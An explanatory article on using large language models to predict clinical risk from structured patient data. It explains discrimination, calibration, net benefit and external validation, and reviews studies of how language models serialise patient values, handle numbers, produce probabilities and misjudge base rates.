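# Large language models as risk predictors from structured clinical data: calibration and external validity

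## Background: predicting a patient's risk, and judging the prediction

A clinical prediction model takes a patient's recorded data and returns the probability that the patient has a certain disease now or will have a certain event later. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 300 such models for cardiovascular disease and more than 600 for the course of covid-19, and says that very few reach routine use. Statisticians build most clinical prediction models from the records of past patients whose outcomes they know. A newer approach skips that step and uses a general-purpose large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Its training text includes a good deal of medicine, so a user can type in a patient's age, blood pressure and blood results and ask how likely the patient is to die.

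A model's predictions can be judged by whether they rank patients correctly by risk and by whether the predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs. A model can do well on one without the other, and treatment decisions usually need both.

### One patient, one row

A hypothetical 71-year-old woman entered intensive care yesterday morning with pneumonia. Her record includes a heart rate of 112 beats per minute, a systolic blood pressure of 94 mmHg, an oxygen saturation of 90%, a lactate of 3.6 mmol/L and a creatinine of 1.9 mg/dL. These are structured clinical data because each is a named field with a value. A doctor's note describing the same morning would be free text. In a spreadsheet, her data would fill one row. The last column, still empty, is for the outcome, coded 1 if she dies in hospital and 0 if she leaves alive.

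A prediction task also needs a prediction time and a time horizon. The prediction time is when the model makes its prediction, say 24 hours after the patient arrived, and the model may use only what the record held by then. Including a lactate result from day three would leak future information into the prediction. The time horizon is how far ahead the model must predict, for instance 28 days, or until discharge. *EHRSHOT* (Wornow, Steinberg and colleagues, 2023), a set of 15 prediction tasks on hospital records, fixes both for every task, with a window of 30 days for readmission, 7 days for a long stay, and the rest of the admission for a transfer to intensive care. One patient can supply several rows. For example, the test set for the long-stay task has 2,195 labelled predictions from 1,238 people.

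These choices change the outcome's prevalence, which is the share of patients who have it. Prevalence matters for almost every score below. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023) report in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* that 2.1% of all hospital admissions in their Boston data ended in death in hospital, against 11.6% of admissions to intensive care. The intensive care figure rises to 38.6% when deaths within one year are counted.

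### The models

Logistic regression is the oldest of the methods in common use here. It multiplies each of the patient's values by a weight, adds the results to a constant, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ))

The x's are the patient's values. The b's are weights fitted to data from past patients, chosen to make the recorded outcomes most probable. The sum in the exponent is the log-odds (or logit) of the outcome, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), which is used again below in the measures of calibration. Intensive care has relied on such equations for years. *The eICU Collaborative Research Database* (Pollard, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) describes APACHE IV, a logistic regression that predicts death from the first 24 hours of data. Hospitals use it to compare their results.

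Gradient-boosted trees are more flexible than logistic regression. A decision tree sorts patients with yes-or-no questions (is lactate above 2? is the patient over 65?) and assigns a number to the end of each branch. Boosting builds many small trees in sequence, fitting each one to the errors left by the earlier trees, and converts the sum of their outputs into a probability. Trees can learn that low blood pressure is more dangerous when lactate is high, without anyone specifying that interaction in advance. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are widely used programs for this. The extra flexibility doesn't always improve predictions. On EHRSHOT, Wornow and colleagues found that logistic regression performed about as well as LightGBM. Both methods need local patients with known outcomes, and they are the conventional models to compare a language model against.

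A large language model is a neural network, typically with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Its developers train it on an enormous body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. This training exposes the model to what people have written about lactate, pneumonia and dying in intensive care, but doesn't require a table of patients that records who died. Because the model takes text as input, the invented patient's row must first be converted into text ("The patient is a 71-year-old woman. Heart rate: 112…"), a step known as serialisation.

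Local patients with known outcomes can enter at different points, or not at all:

- In zero-shot use, the prompt contains the patient's values and the question, and no labelled patients.
- In-context learning, also called few-shot prompting, adds a handful of other patients to the prompt together with what happened to them. The weights stay as they were, and the examples have no effect on any later prompt that leaves them out.
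- Fine-tuning changes the weights, by further training on labelled patients. Researchers often do this cheaply, by training small added matrices (a method called LoRA) and leaving the original weights alone.

EHRSHOT uses "few-shot" in a second sense, to mean adapting or training a model on a small number of labelled patients, with or without a prompt.

Two other families of models are also pretrained, but not on general text. An electronic health record (EHR) foundation model learns from sequences of medical codes. Wornow and colleagues released one, CLMBR-T-base, which has 141 million weights and learned to predict the next code in the records of 2.57 million Stanford patients. A tabular foundation model, such as TabPFN or TabICL, learns from many artificial tables. It can then make predictions on a new table without changing its weights, but it needs labelled rows from that table as examples.

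### Scoring two models on 1,000 patients

Suppose 1,000 patients enter a hospital and 26 die there. Model A predicts the hospital's average risk of death, 2.6%, for every patient. Model B predicts a 90% risk for the 26 who die and 30% for the 974 who survive.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk, 26 who die | 0.026 | 0.9 |
| Predicted risk, 974 who survive | 0.026 | 0.3 |
| AUROC (best 1) | 0.5 | 1.0 |
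| Brier score (best 0) | 0.025 | 0.088 |
| Expected calibration error (best 0) | 0 | 0.29 |
| Deaths predicted in total | 26 | 316 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination, meaning how well a model ranks patients. Take every possible pair of one patient who died and one who survived, which here makes 26 × 974 = 25,324 pairs, and count how often the patient who died had the higher predicted risk. A tie counts as half:

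AUROC = (correctly ordered pairs + ½ × tied pairs) / (N₁ × N₀)

N₁ is the number of patients with the outcome and N₀ the number without. Model A gives both patients in every pair the same risk, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as random guessing. Model B orders every pair correctly. The AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine dividing every prediction of a prostate cancer model by ten. The AUROC would stay the same, but a man with a 40% risk would be told it was 4% and would reasonably decline a biopsy he needed.

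When the outcome is rare, many machine learning papers also report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome. Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags. AUPRC averages precision across all levels of recall, and a model that guesses at random has an AUPRC equal to the prevalence. An AUPRC of 0.30 is therefore no better than guessing if 30% of patients die, but more than ten times the chance level if 2.6% do. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) reject the common claim that AUROC is misleading when outcomes are rare. They also say that no AUROC, however high, shows that a model is useful.

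The Brier score is the mean squared gap between the predicted probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 or 0:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

For Model B, the 26 deaths contribute 26 × 0.1² = 0.26 and the 974 survivors contribute 974 × 0.3² = 87.66. Dividing the sum by 1,000 gives a Brier score of 0.088. Almost all of the penalty comes from assigning the survivors a 30% risk of death. Model B ranks patients perfectly, but its Brier score is more than three times as bad as that of a model that doesn't rank them.

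Brier scores are easy to misread because they depend heavily on prevalence. A model that gives everyone the average risk scores prevalence × (1 − prevalence): 0.25 if half the patients have the outcome, 0.09 if a tenth do, and 0.025 in this hospital. A published Brier score of 0.03 would look excellent but be worse than Model A's. The scaled Brier score corrects for this by taking 1 minus the ratio of the model's score to that baseline, which gives 0 for Model A and about −2.5 for Model B. Hoessly (2026), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, adds that even a model that gave every patient their exact true risk would not score 0, since whether a patient with a 20% risk dies is partly chance. Comparisons therefore make sense only within one population. He also discusses a patient whose true risk is 10%. A prediction of 0% has a better expected Brier score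 (0.1) than a prediction of 25% (0.1125), although many doctors would not prefer the model that rules the event out.

### Calibration

The Brier score mixes ranking with calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and what happens. Calibration on its own asks something simpler: of the patients to whom a model gives a 10% risk, do about 10 in 100 have the outcome? Model A passes, since it gives everyone 2.6% and 2.6% die, though it says nothing about who. Model B fails badly, and its risks add up to 316 deaths where 26 occurred. (A model that assumes too high a prevalence can end up in this position.)

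The expected calibration error, ECE, sorts patients into groups by predicted risk. In each group it takes the absolute difference between the average prediction p̄ and the observed share with the outcome ȳ, then weights by the group's size:

ECE = Σ (N_g / N) × |p̄_g − ȳ_g|

Grouping Model B's predictions by its two risk levels gives an ECE of 0.026 × |0.9 − 1| + 0.974 × |0.3 − 0| = 0.295. If one makes ten groups of 100 instead, as many studies do, the top group mixes the 26 deaths with 74 survivors, their errors partly cancel, and the ECE drops slightly to 0.290. Chance also affects the ECE, even when the predicted risks are exactly correct. Van Calster and colleagues simulated 2,000 datasets of 1,000 patients each for their 2024 guidance, and the correct risks had an average ECE of 0.033. When deaths are rare, a small ECE can also mean very little. A model that predicted zero risk of death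 for all 1,000 patients in this example would have an ECE of 0.026.

The calibration intercept and slope say which way the errors run, and ECE does not. Both come from fitting a small logistic regression to the test patients, with the logit of the model's own prediction as the only input:

Intercept a: logit P(y = 1) = a + logit(p)
Slope b: logit P(y = 1) = c + b × logit(p)

The intercept should be 0. A negative intercept means that the predicted risks are too high overall, and a positive one means that they are too low. The slope should be 1 (the constant c in the second equation only lets the slope fit freely). A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, with high risks predicted too high and low risks too low, and a slope above 1 means that they are not extreme enough. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, explain that overfitting, where a model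 fits chance patterns in its training data, typically produces a slope below 1.

The calibration slope and intercept are on the log-odds scale, which makes them hard to picture. In an example from the 2024 guidance, ADNEX, a model for telling malignant from benign ovarian tumours, had an AUROC of 0.91, a slope of 0.93 and an intercept of 0.81 in 894 new patients. It ranked patients very well and the spread of its predictions was about right, but it underestimated risk, and there were 23% more cancers than it predicted. Adding 0.81 to the log-odds raises a predicted risk of 10% to 20%. With a slope of 0.5 and no other error, predictions of 90% and 10% should have been 75% and 25%.

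Model B's intercept is about −3.1, which means it grossly overestimates risk. Its slope has no finite value because its predictions completely separate the patients who died from those who survived. Model A has no slope either, because it predicts the same risk for every patient. Real models rarely behave like this, but an intercept near 0 and a slope near 1 can still hide a curve that is too high in one range and too low in another. Van Calster and colleagues therefore recommended in 2019 that researchers plot observed against predicted risk. For a precise plot, they cite a minimum of 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without. At 2.6% mortality, 200 deaths would require testing the model on about 7,700 patients.

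Researchers have been slow to report calibration. EHRSHOT scores models only on AUROC and AUPRC, and *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of machine learning in cardiac surgery, describes calibration as the performance measure that prediction studies most often leave out.

### From a risk to a treatment

The omission matters because guidelines and protocols often base treatment on the predicted risk itself, for example "treat if the risk is above 20%", and not only on how patients rank. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues give an example from Britain. Two models for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham, had nearly the same AUROC in a test on 2 million patients (0.771 and 0.776, respectively). QRISK2 was well calibrated, but Framingham overestimated risk. A 20% threshold would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment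 under QRISK2 and 206 under Framingham, almost twice as many.

A threshold like that depends on how a treatment's benefit compares with its harm. Vickers and colleagues imagine a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and gives 1% of those who take it an equally serious side effect. For a patient with a 10% risk, the drug lowers the risk of a heart attack by one percentage point, which the 1% risk of the side effect cancels out, so 10% is the lowest risk at which treatment makes sense. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would fall to 5%. In odds, 10% is 1 to 9, so a doctor who treats at 10% is in effect willing to treat nine patients needlessly to treat one who needs it.

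Net benefit turns this into a score. At threshold t, count the true positives TP (patients at or above t who have the outcome) and the false positives FP (patients at or above t who do not):

Net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t)

One then compares the model's net benefit with that of two default policies that need no model, treating everyone and treating no one. Treating no one always has a net benefit of 0. In the hospital with 26 deaths, at a threshold of 10%, Model B flags all 1,000 patients. Its net benefit is 0.026 − 0.974/9 = −0.082, the same as treating everyone and worse than treating no one. Model A flags nobody and scores 0. At a threshold of 50%, Model B has 26 true positives and no false positives, which gives the highest possible net benefit, 0.026. Its AUROC is 1.0 at both thresholds. A hospital with enough labelled patients of its own could recalibrate Model B without changing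 how it ranks patients, but a doctor who sees "30%" can't tell that the figure should be zero. Calibration alone doesn't make a model useful either. Model A is calibrated, but it can never beat both default policies, because at any threshold it flags either everyone or no one.

Many papers instead report measures based on counts of right and wrong classifications at some cut-off. Accuracy is the share of patients classified correctly, and predicting that nobody will die gives an accuracy of 97.4% here. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model leaves unflagged. The F1 score combines precision and recall as 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where FN is the number of patients with the outcome whom the model missed. None of these measures accounts for how much worse one type of error is than the other. In the simulation from the 2024 guidance, with a threshold of 10%, the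 correct risks had an accuracy of 0.41. Deliberately distorting them, by doubling the log-odds and subtracting one, raised accuracy to 0.71 but lowered net benefit from 0.23 to 0.16. In a cancer example where missing a tumour could be fatal, Assel and Vickers (2025), in *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently*, found that F1 favoured a more specific test while net benefit favoured the most sensitive one. The Brier score does not solve the problem, because its ranking of tests can change inappropriately with prevalence, as Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017) showed in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*.

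### Where the test patients come from

Each of these scores describes a model's performance on one particular set of patients, and a model scores best on the patients used to build it. Collins and colleagues demonstrated this with a logistic regression that predicts death within 28 days of an injury. Its AUROC was 0.815 when they developed it on all 20,207 patients in a large trial. When they refitted it on small samples and evaluated it on those same samples, the AUROC ranged from 0.7 to just under 1.

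Internal validation estimates a model's performance on new patients from the same population. Researchers may hold back part of the data for testing, rotate which part is held back (cross-validation), or refit the model on many random resamples (bootstrapping). Collins and colleagues advise against a single random split because it wastes data when there are few patients and provides little information when there are many. In all these methods, the test and training patients come from the same hospital and period, and their laboratory tests were run on the same machines.

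Models lose some of their measured performance in external validation. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes temporal validation, on patients from the same place at a different time, from geographic validation, on patients from somewhere else. Calibration usually suffers more than ranking in both. The calibration of EuroSCORE, which predicts death after heart surgery, drifted over time in a study of 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011. At the start, the model predicted an average mortality of 5.6%, and actual mortality was 4.1%. By the end, predicted mortality had risen to 7.6% while actual mortality had fallen to 2.8%. The AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline, so it did not reveal the worsening calibration.

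A change of location can harm a model's performance just as much. A model for predicting death from covid-19, tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries, had a pooled AUROC of 0.77 and a calibration slope of 0.50. In a new group, the actual number of deaths could be anywhere from a quarter of the predicted number to almost twice that number. A good result at one outside hospital therefore shows only that the model works at that hospital.

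This vocabulary applies a little awkwardly to a zero-shot language model, because no one fitted the model to patients at a first hospital. A test at a second hospital then checks the prompt and any threshold or correction that the researchers chose at the first.

Much of the research relies on a few collections of records:

- MIMIC-IV, in the version that Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2024), in *MIMIC-IV*, describe, covers 364,627 patients who came to the emergency department or intensive care units of one Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess, between 2008 and 2022.
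- eICU holds 200,859 stays in the intensive care and related units of 208 hospitals across the United States in 2014 and 2015, and the Boston hospital is not among them, so the two make a natural pair for geographic validation.
- EHRSHOT contains the full coded histories of 6,739 Stanford patients, including people who never saw an emergency department or intensive care unit.
- UK Biobank follows about half a million British volunteers over many years, and researchers must submit a protocol for review before they can use it.

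Researchers now use language models as well as conventional ones on these data. *Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders* (2025) applied general-purpose models to EHRSHOT's tasks. *EHR Representation Learning with Multi-Granularity Cauchy-Schwarz Contrastive Learning* (November 2026) still uses EHRSHOT, together with three familiar MIMIC-IV outcomes: death in hospital, a stay of more than seven days, and readmission within 30 days.

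## How a language model turns patient values into a probability

A logistic regression has a separate weight for each of the patient's values, whereas a language model receives the values as one string of text and processes all of it with the same billions of weights. Turning a patient's row into a risk therefore takes steps that a conventional model lacks, and each can lose information.

### Writing the row as text

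The 71-year-old woman with pneumonia could enter a prompt in any of these forms:

- Sentences: "The patient is a 71-year-old woman with pneumonia. Her heart rate is 112 beats per minute. Her lactate is 3.6 mmol/L."
- A list: "Age: 71; Sex: female; Diagnosis: pneumonia; Heart rate: 112 bpm; Lactate: 3.6 mmol/L"
- JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data: {"age": 71, "sex": "female", "diagnosis": "pneumonia", "heart_rate_bpm": 112, "lactate_mmol_L": 3.6}

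*LLM4CKD* (2026), a study of screening for chronic kidney disease, presents patient values as both sentences and lists. Nguyen, Shiri and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?*, wrote the same MIMIC-IV vital signs as JSON, in a fixed sentence, and in the style of real clinical notes. The note style averaged 1,480 tokens, compared with 551 for the fixed sentence. Wang, You and colleagues (2025), in *REACT-LLM*, tried five formats and found that the best one varied between models. *EHRStruct* (2025) reports no format that consistently helped on tasks requiring clinical knowledge.

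Researchers must also decide how much of the record to write out, since an intensive care patient can have hundreds of measurements in two days. Wang and colleagues reduced each of 115 vital signs and laboratory tests to its median over the first 24 hours. *TRIAGE* (Jang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) instead lists the individual measurements in chronological order. Medians keep the prompt short but omit trends, such as falling blood pressure.

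Units matter more for a language model than for a conventional model. A logistic regression receives no units and doesn't need them, because its weight for creatinine is fitted to values in the same unit as those it is later applied to. A language model has to connect the number to what people have written about creatinine. The woman's 1.9 mg/dL is moderately raised and equals 168 µmol/L. Without a unit, the model has to infer which scale the hospital uses.

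Logistic regression needs a number for every variable, so analysts fill in missing values with something like the average. A prompt can leave the variable out, as Jang and colleagues did with data in which about two thirds of the possible measurements were missing. This is easier but can lose information, because the absence of a test can itself be informative. Doctors who order no lactate test probably don't suspect shock, and a conventional model can learn that from local patients if it has a column for "not measured". A language model doesn't get this information from a prompt that omits lactate.

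### Splitting numbers into tokens

Before the model processes the prompt, a program called a tokeniser splits it into tokens. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) describes two common ways of splitting numbers. Qwen models use one token per digit, so a heart rate of 112 becomes three tokens. Newer Llama models and OpenAI's open-weight models have a token for every number of up to three digits, so 112 is a single token and longer numbers are split into chunks. If the chunks are cut from the left, a platelet count of 90000 becomes 900 and 00, while a count of 110000 becomes 110 and 000, so the smaller count starts with the larger token.

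The model then looks up a learned list of numbers for each token. Tokens have no built-in numerical order, so the model has to learn from text that 112 is larger than 94. The survey *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the well-known mistake of claiming that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 to this lack of built-in order.

Tokenisation is probably not the main obstacle, though. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found that models with multi-digit tokens still add digit by digit internally and solve at least 99% of simple sums. In *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model with one token per digit, and it did worse than other models.

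Language models have more trouble when a task involves several values. Nguyen and colleagues asked 17 models, most of them small, 1,624 questions about vital signs. Most of the models read a single requested value correctly more than 85% of the time. They did much worse at finding when a value first crossed a threshold or counting abnormal readings, and some scored below 15% on these tasks. A risk estimate may depend on this kind of comparison.

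### Token probabilities and stated probabilities

After the last token of the prompt, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. (Machine learning papers call these scores logits, the same word that statisticians use for log-odds.) The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether the patient will die in hospital, researchers usually apply it to the two answer tokens alone:

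P(yes) = e^(s_yes/T) / (e^(s_yes/T) + e^(s_no/T))

Here s_yes and s_no are the two scores, and T is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature pulls the result towards 50%. With more answer options, the denominator has one term for each. If "yes" scores 14.1 and "no" scores 15.0, the token probability of death is 29%. The formula can also be written as 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_yes − s_no)/T)), the same curve as in logistic regression. At a temperature of 1, the gap between the two scores is the log-odds.

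A stated probability is simpler to get. The user asks for the risk as a number, and the model writes "30%". This works with every model, including commercial ones whose providers hide token probabilities. *Probabilistic Medical Predictions of Large Language Models* (Gu, Desai and colleagues, 2024) named Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude as examples at the time.

The written number is coarse because the model generates it as text, token by token. Suppose "20" has a probability of 0.40 as the next token and "15" has 0.35. A model set to choose the most likely token writes 20. It also writes 20 for a slightly healthier patient for whom the probabilities are 0.38 and 0.37, so the written number doesn't show the difference between the patients. Jang and colleagues measured this effect on 3,228 intensive care patients from MIMIC-III, the predecessor of MIMIC-IV. They asked two open-weight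 models for the risk of death in hospital, without letting them reason first.

| | Stated probability | Token probability |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b: distinct values | 55 | 1,375 |
| gpt-oss-120b: share of patients on the seven commonest values | 75.3% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-14B: distinct values | 37 | 137 |
| Qwen3-14B: share of patients on the seven commonest values | 86.5% | 14.0% |

A single number accounted for 37% of gpt-oss-120b's stated risks. Patients with the same stated risk are tied, so the model can't rank them against each other.

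The favoured values are mostly round numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to rate their confidence in their own answers to general knowledge and mathematics questions, which is a different task from rating a patient's risk. On a scale from 0 to 100, between 89% and 97% of the ratings were multiples of five. On an unusual scale from 0 to 73, between 71% and 83% were. When GPT-5.2 drew its tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, 88% of the ratings were still multiples of five, so the model must put most of the probability on round numbers. Dai and Wang attribute this to how often such numbers occur in training text. That is plausible, since people write "a 20% risk" far more often than "a 17% risk", but the study did not measure those frequencies.

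The finer values of token probabilities are an advantage only if they carry information. Gu and colleagues compared token probabilities with stated ones in six open-weight models, using medical exam questions and questions about patients' notes. Token probabilities separated right from wrong answers better in nearly every case, particularly in small models. None of these data were tables of patient values, however. In *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) gave two older models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-70B, tables of vital signs and laboratory results from 660 hospital patients and asked about sepsis, arrhythmia and heart failure. The token probability lay between 0.323 and 0.337 whatever the patient's values. Both kinds of probability performed about as well as chance, with an average AUROC of 0.50 for token probabilities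 and 0.51 for stated ones.

A token probability is a model's estimate of how likely a word is to come next in the text. Training doesn't force it to equal the share of similar patients who die, which is what the doctor wants to know. *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that models can state the right probability when asked, for instance about a roll of two dice, even when their token probabilities don't match it.

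Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which makes their token probabilities worse estimates of risk. When Jang and colleagues allowed this, gpt-oss-120b gave its chosen answer a token probability of at least 0.9998 for all 3,228 patients. In 71.7% of cases the reasoning ended with a verdict such as "this patient is likely to die", and after that sentence "yes" is nearly certain to be the next word, however doubtful the case was. One remedy is to generate many answers for each patient and use the share that predict death. With gpt-oss-120b, this took about 30 answers per patient to beat a single stated risk on AUPRC. Jang and colleagues therefore used stated risks when they tested untrained reasoning models, even though stated risks are coarse.

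### The base-rate argument

Whichever number one uses, it should reflect how common the outcome is at this hospital, and the patient's row doesn't contain that information. Bayes' theorem shows what happens if a model gets it wrong. In terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are prevalence / (1 − prevalence). The likelihood ratio says how much more common this patient's values are among people who die than among people who survive. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

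logit(p) = logit(prevalence) + log(likelihood ratio)

If a model assumes the wrong prevalence but weights the evidence correctly, every patient's log-odds are off by the same constant, logit(assumed prevalence) − logit(true prevalence).

If a model assumes 20% mortality on a ward where 2% of patients die, its prior odds are 0.25 instead of 0.0204, so all of its predicted odds are 12.25 times too high. A patient whom it puts at 60% has predicted odds of 1.5. Dividing by 12.25 gives 0.122, which is a risk of about 11%. Similarly, a predicted 90% should be 42%, and a predicted 20% should be 2%. The error does not change the order of the patients or the AUROC. The calibration slope is 1 and the intercept is about −2.5 (minus the natural logarithm of 12.25). In a logistic regression, this would be an error in the constant b₀ alone, which training on local data usually sets correctly without deliberate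 effort.

Large overestimates do occur. Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *MedJev*, report an average predicted risk of death of 31.2% among patients whose actual death rate was 2.6%. But we can't tell from an average that is too high whether the assumed prevalence is the only thing wrong, so this result isn't enough to support the argument.

First, patients with the same outcome must have similar clinical values in both places. For example, those who die on the 2% ward must have the same spread of lactate values as those who die where mortality is 20%. This may well be false, because wards with few deaths often treat different diseases. Second, the assumed prevalence must be the same for every patient, but a phrase like "admitted to intensive care" in some of the prompts could easily change it.

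Above all, the model has to weigh the evidence correctly. Low blood pressure and high lactate are both signs of shock, and a model that treats them as unrelated pieces of evidence counts the shock twice. Suppose the model above assumes 20% mortality and also doubles the log of every likelihood ratio. When it predicts 60%, the correct risk is about 5%, but the constant correction gives 11%. When it predicts 5%, the correct risk is 0.9%, but the correction gives 0.4%. The corrected risks are too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk patients, and no other constant will fix both. The calibration slope here is 0.5.

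In *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 for the probability of pneumonia in a written case, before a test and after a positive or negative result, and compared its answers with reference ranges. Their figures allow a rough check on a real model. The last column divides the model's odds by the reference odds.

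| | Reference | GPT-4's median | Odds too high by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 25–42% | 72% | 3.6 to 7.7 |
| After a positive result | 46–65% | 95% | 10 to 22 |
| After a negative result | 10–19% | 25% | 1.4 to 3.0 |

The factor differs across the three rows, so the starting risk was not the only error. A positive result multiplied GPT-4's odds by about 7.4, compared with 2.6 in the reference figures, and a negative result divided them by nearly 8, compared with 3. GPT-4 started too high and also gave far too much weight to the test result, whether positive or negative. This is one case and an old model, but a constant can't correct this combination of errors.

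### Learning the weights from rows in the prompt

A language model might learn how to weight the evidence through in-context learning, by working out from labelled patients in the prompt how the variables relate to the outcome. Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, tested whether a language model can do this kind of learning. They gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a training table, its labels and a set of unlabelled test rows in one prompt, and asked for the class of each test row. The model had no tools, so it couldn't write and run a program to fit a classifier.

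Garnelo and Czarnecki began with 19 small tables and checked whether the model, Claude, had memorised them. They removed all training rows of one class, then asked it to classify rows from that class. A method that learns only from the prompt can't predict a class missing from it, and conventional classifiers all scored zero. Claude recovered the missing labels of the well-known breast cancer and iris tables almost perfectly. The researchers discarded four tables as memorised and another four because no conventional classifier beat guessing on them. On the remaining 11, Claude scored about 0.42 on a scale where 0 means always choosing the most common class and 1 means matching the best conventional classifier.

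They then tested five explanations for the poor result:

| Suspected cause | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The classes overlap | Move one class away from the other until they separate completely | The model improved less than any other method, and reached only about 0.4 |
| Plain text hides the columns | Include the correct answer as one of the columns | Near-perfect scores with up to 60 other columns |
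| Numbers have too many digits | Round to 1, 4 or 8 decimal places | No change |
| Too many test rows at once | Ask about half or a quarter of them | No change |
| Too many columns | Replace the columns with a chosen number of random mixtures of them | The score fell as columns were added |

Only the last explanation fit the results. The eight conventional methods performed as well or better as columns were added, because more mixtures preserve more of the original information. The language model got worse, and with about 16 or more columns it did no better than guessing on most tables. The same happened with artificial data in which two informative numbers were spread over as many as 64 columns. The rounding experiment is weaker evidence than the others because it shortens the numbers without changing how the tokeniser splits them.

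Garnelo and Czarnecki then tested which conventional method Claude most resembles. They created 20 artificial tasks with only two variables, so that each patient-like row is a point on a plane and the classes form shapes such as spirals, rings or a checkerboard. The prompt contained 60 labelled points, and Claude classified 400 more on a regular grid. They repeated this ten times in different orders, took a majority vote for each grid point, and compared the resulting map with those of 252 configurations of conventional classifiers. The closest match was a Gaussian process, a method that predicts from nearby labelled points and gives them less influence the further away they are. It agreed with Claude on 91.6% of the grid, compared with 91.0% for copying the label of the nearest point. Qwen3-235B, the only other model they tried, also behaved most like methods based on distance.

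On the 11 larger tables, the language model no longer resembled any of the 252 classifiers. The closest agreed with it on only 64.8% of predictions, and the 30 closest all agreed on between 64.0% and 64.8%. The researchers also tested whether the model might follow an ordinary method but guess more often as columns are added. They replaced a growing share of each classifier's predictions with the most common class, which raised agreement by at most 0.64 percentage points.

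The drop from 91.6% to 64.8% probably overstates the contrast somewhat, because predictions on the smaller tables were decided by a majority vote over ten runs, which removes much of the randomness in the model's answers, while each prediction on the larger tables came from a single run. The model's description of its method was also of little help. In a separate experiment on the two-variable tasks, the rule in its output fitted the data in only 6 of 20 cases, and in 10 neither the rule nor the predictions did. Garnelo and Czarnecki conclude that the number of columns limits the model, but they leave open what it computes.

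Only three of these 11 tables concern medical diagnosis (Parkinson's disease, disorders of the spine and skin diseases). Six have subjects such as credit approval and sonar, and two are artificial. None comes from hospital admissions or has death as the outcome. The model also returned classes, not probabilities. Most importantly, the columns were headed 0, 1, 2 and so on. Nothing identified a column as, say, a patient's age, so the model could not use any medical knowledge it had.

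### Getting the weights from medical text

When a prompt names the variables, the model may not need to learn the weights from examples. Doctors and researchers have often written that a high lactate is dangerous, that the risk of death rises with age, and that an oxygen saturation of 90% is worse than one of 98%. A language model that has learned this from its training text has rough values for the b's of a logistic regression before it is given any local patient data. Even rough weights would be useful in a hospital with no labelled data. Applying known weights to 30 variables is also easier than working them out from a table, so the failure that Garnelo and Czarnecki found may not apply here.

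Wang and colleagues' results fit this view, at least for some outcomes. On MIMIC-III, 15 language models given no labelled examples reached AUROCs between 0.70 and 0.87 for death in hospital, compared with 0.91 for the best conventional model, which was trained on 6,600 patients. The language models' training had clearly given them some usable knowledge. They could also pick out and refine lists of variables likely to cause an outcome. For readmission within 30 days, though, their AUROCs were between 0.43 and 0.52, compared with 0.73 for logistic regression. Textbooks describe how failing organs lead to death, but readmission also depends on factors such as housing, follow-up care and a hospital's discharge habits. The definition of readmission may also have contributed to the low AUROCs. It doesn't appear to exclude patients who died in hospital and so couldn't be readmitted, which would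 lower the AUROC of a model that gives the sickest patients the highest risk.

A language model can predict death in hospital as well as a model trained on labelled patients. Lee and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.926 for MedJev, which used no labelled patients, and 0.902 for XGBoost, which was trained on at most 1,000. The difference could be due to chance.

Text is a poor source for other parts of the calculation. It can't supply the death rate on a particular ward, and it seldom shows how much a raised lactate adds to the risk once the blood pressure is known. In *XAI4LLM*, Nazary, Deldjoo and colleagues (2024) tried to fill such gaps for ChatGPT with 920 heart disease records. They trained conventional models, extracted how much each variable mattered, and put that into the prompt along with some labelled examples. ChatGPT came considerably closer to the conventional models, which suggests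 that its own weighting of the variables could be improved, although the better weights came from labelled patients.

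## Retrospective benchmarks: how well untrained language models rank patients

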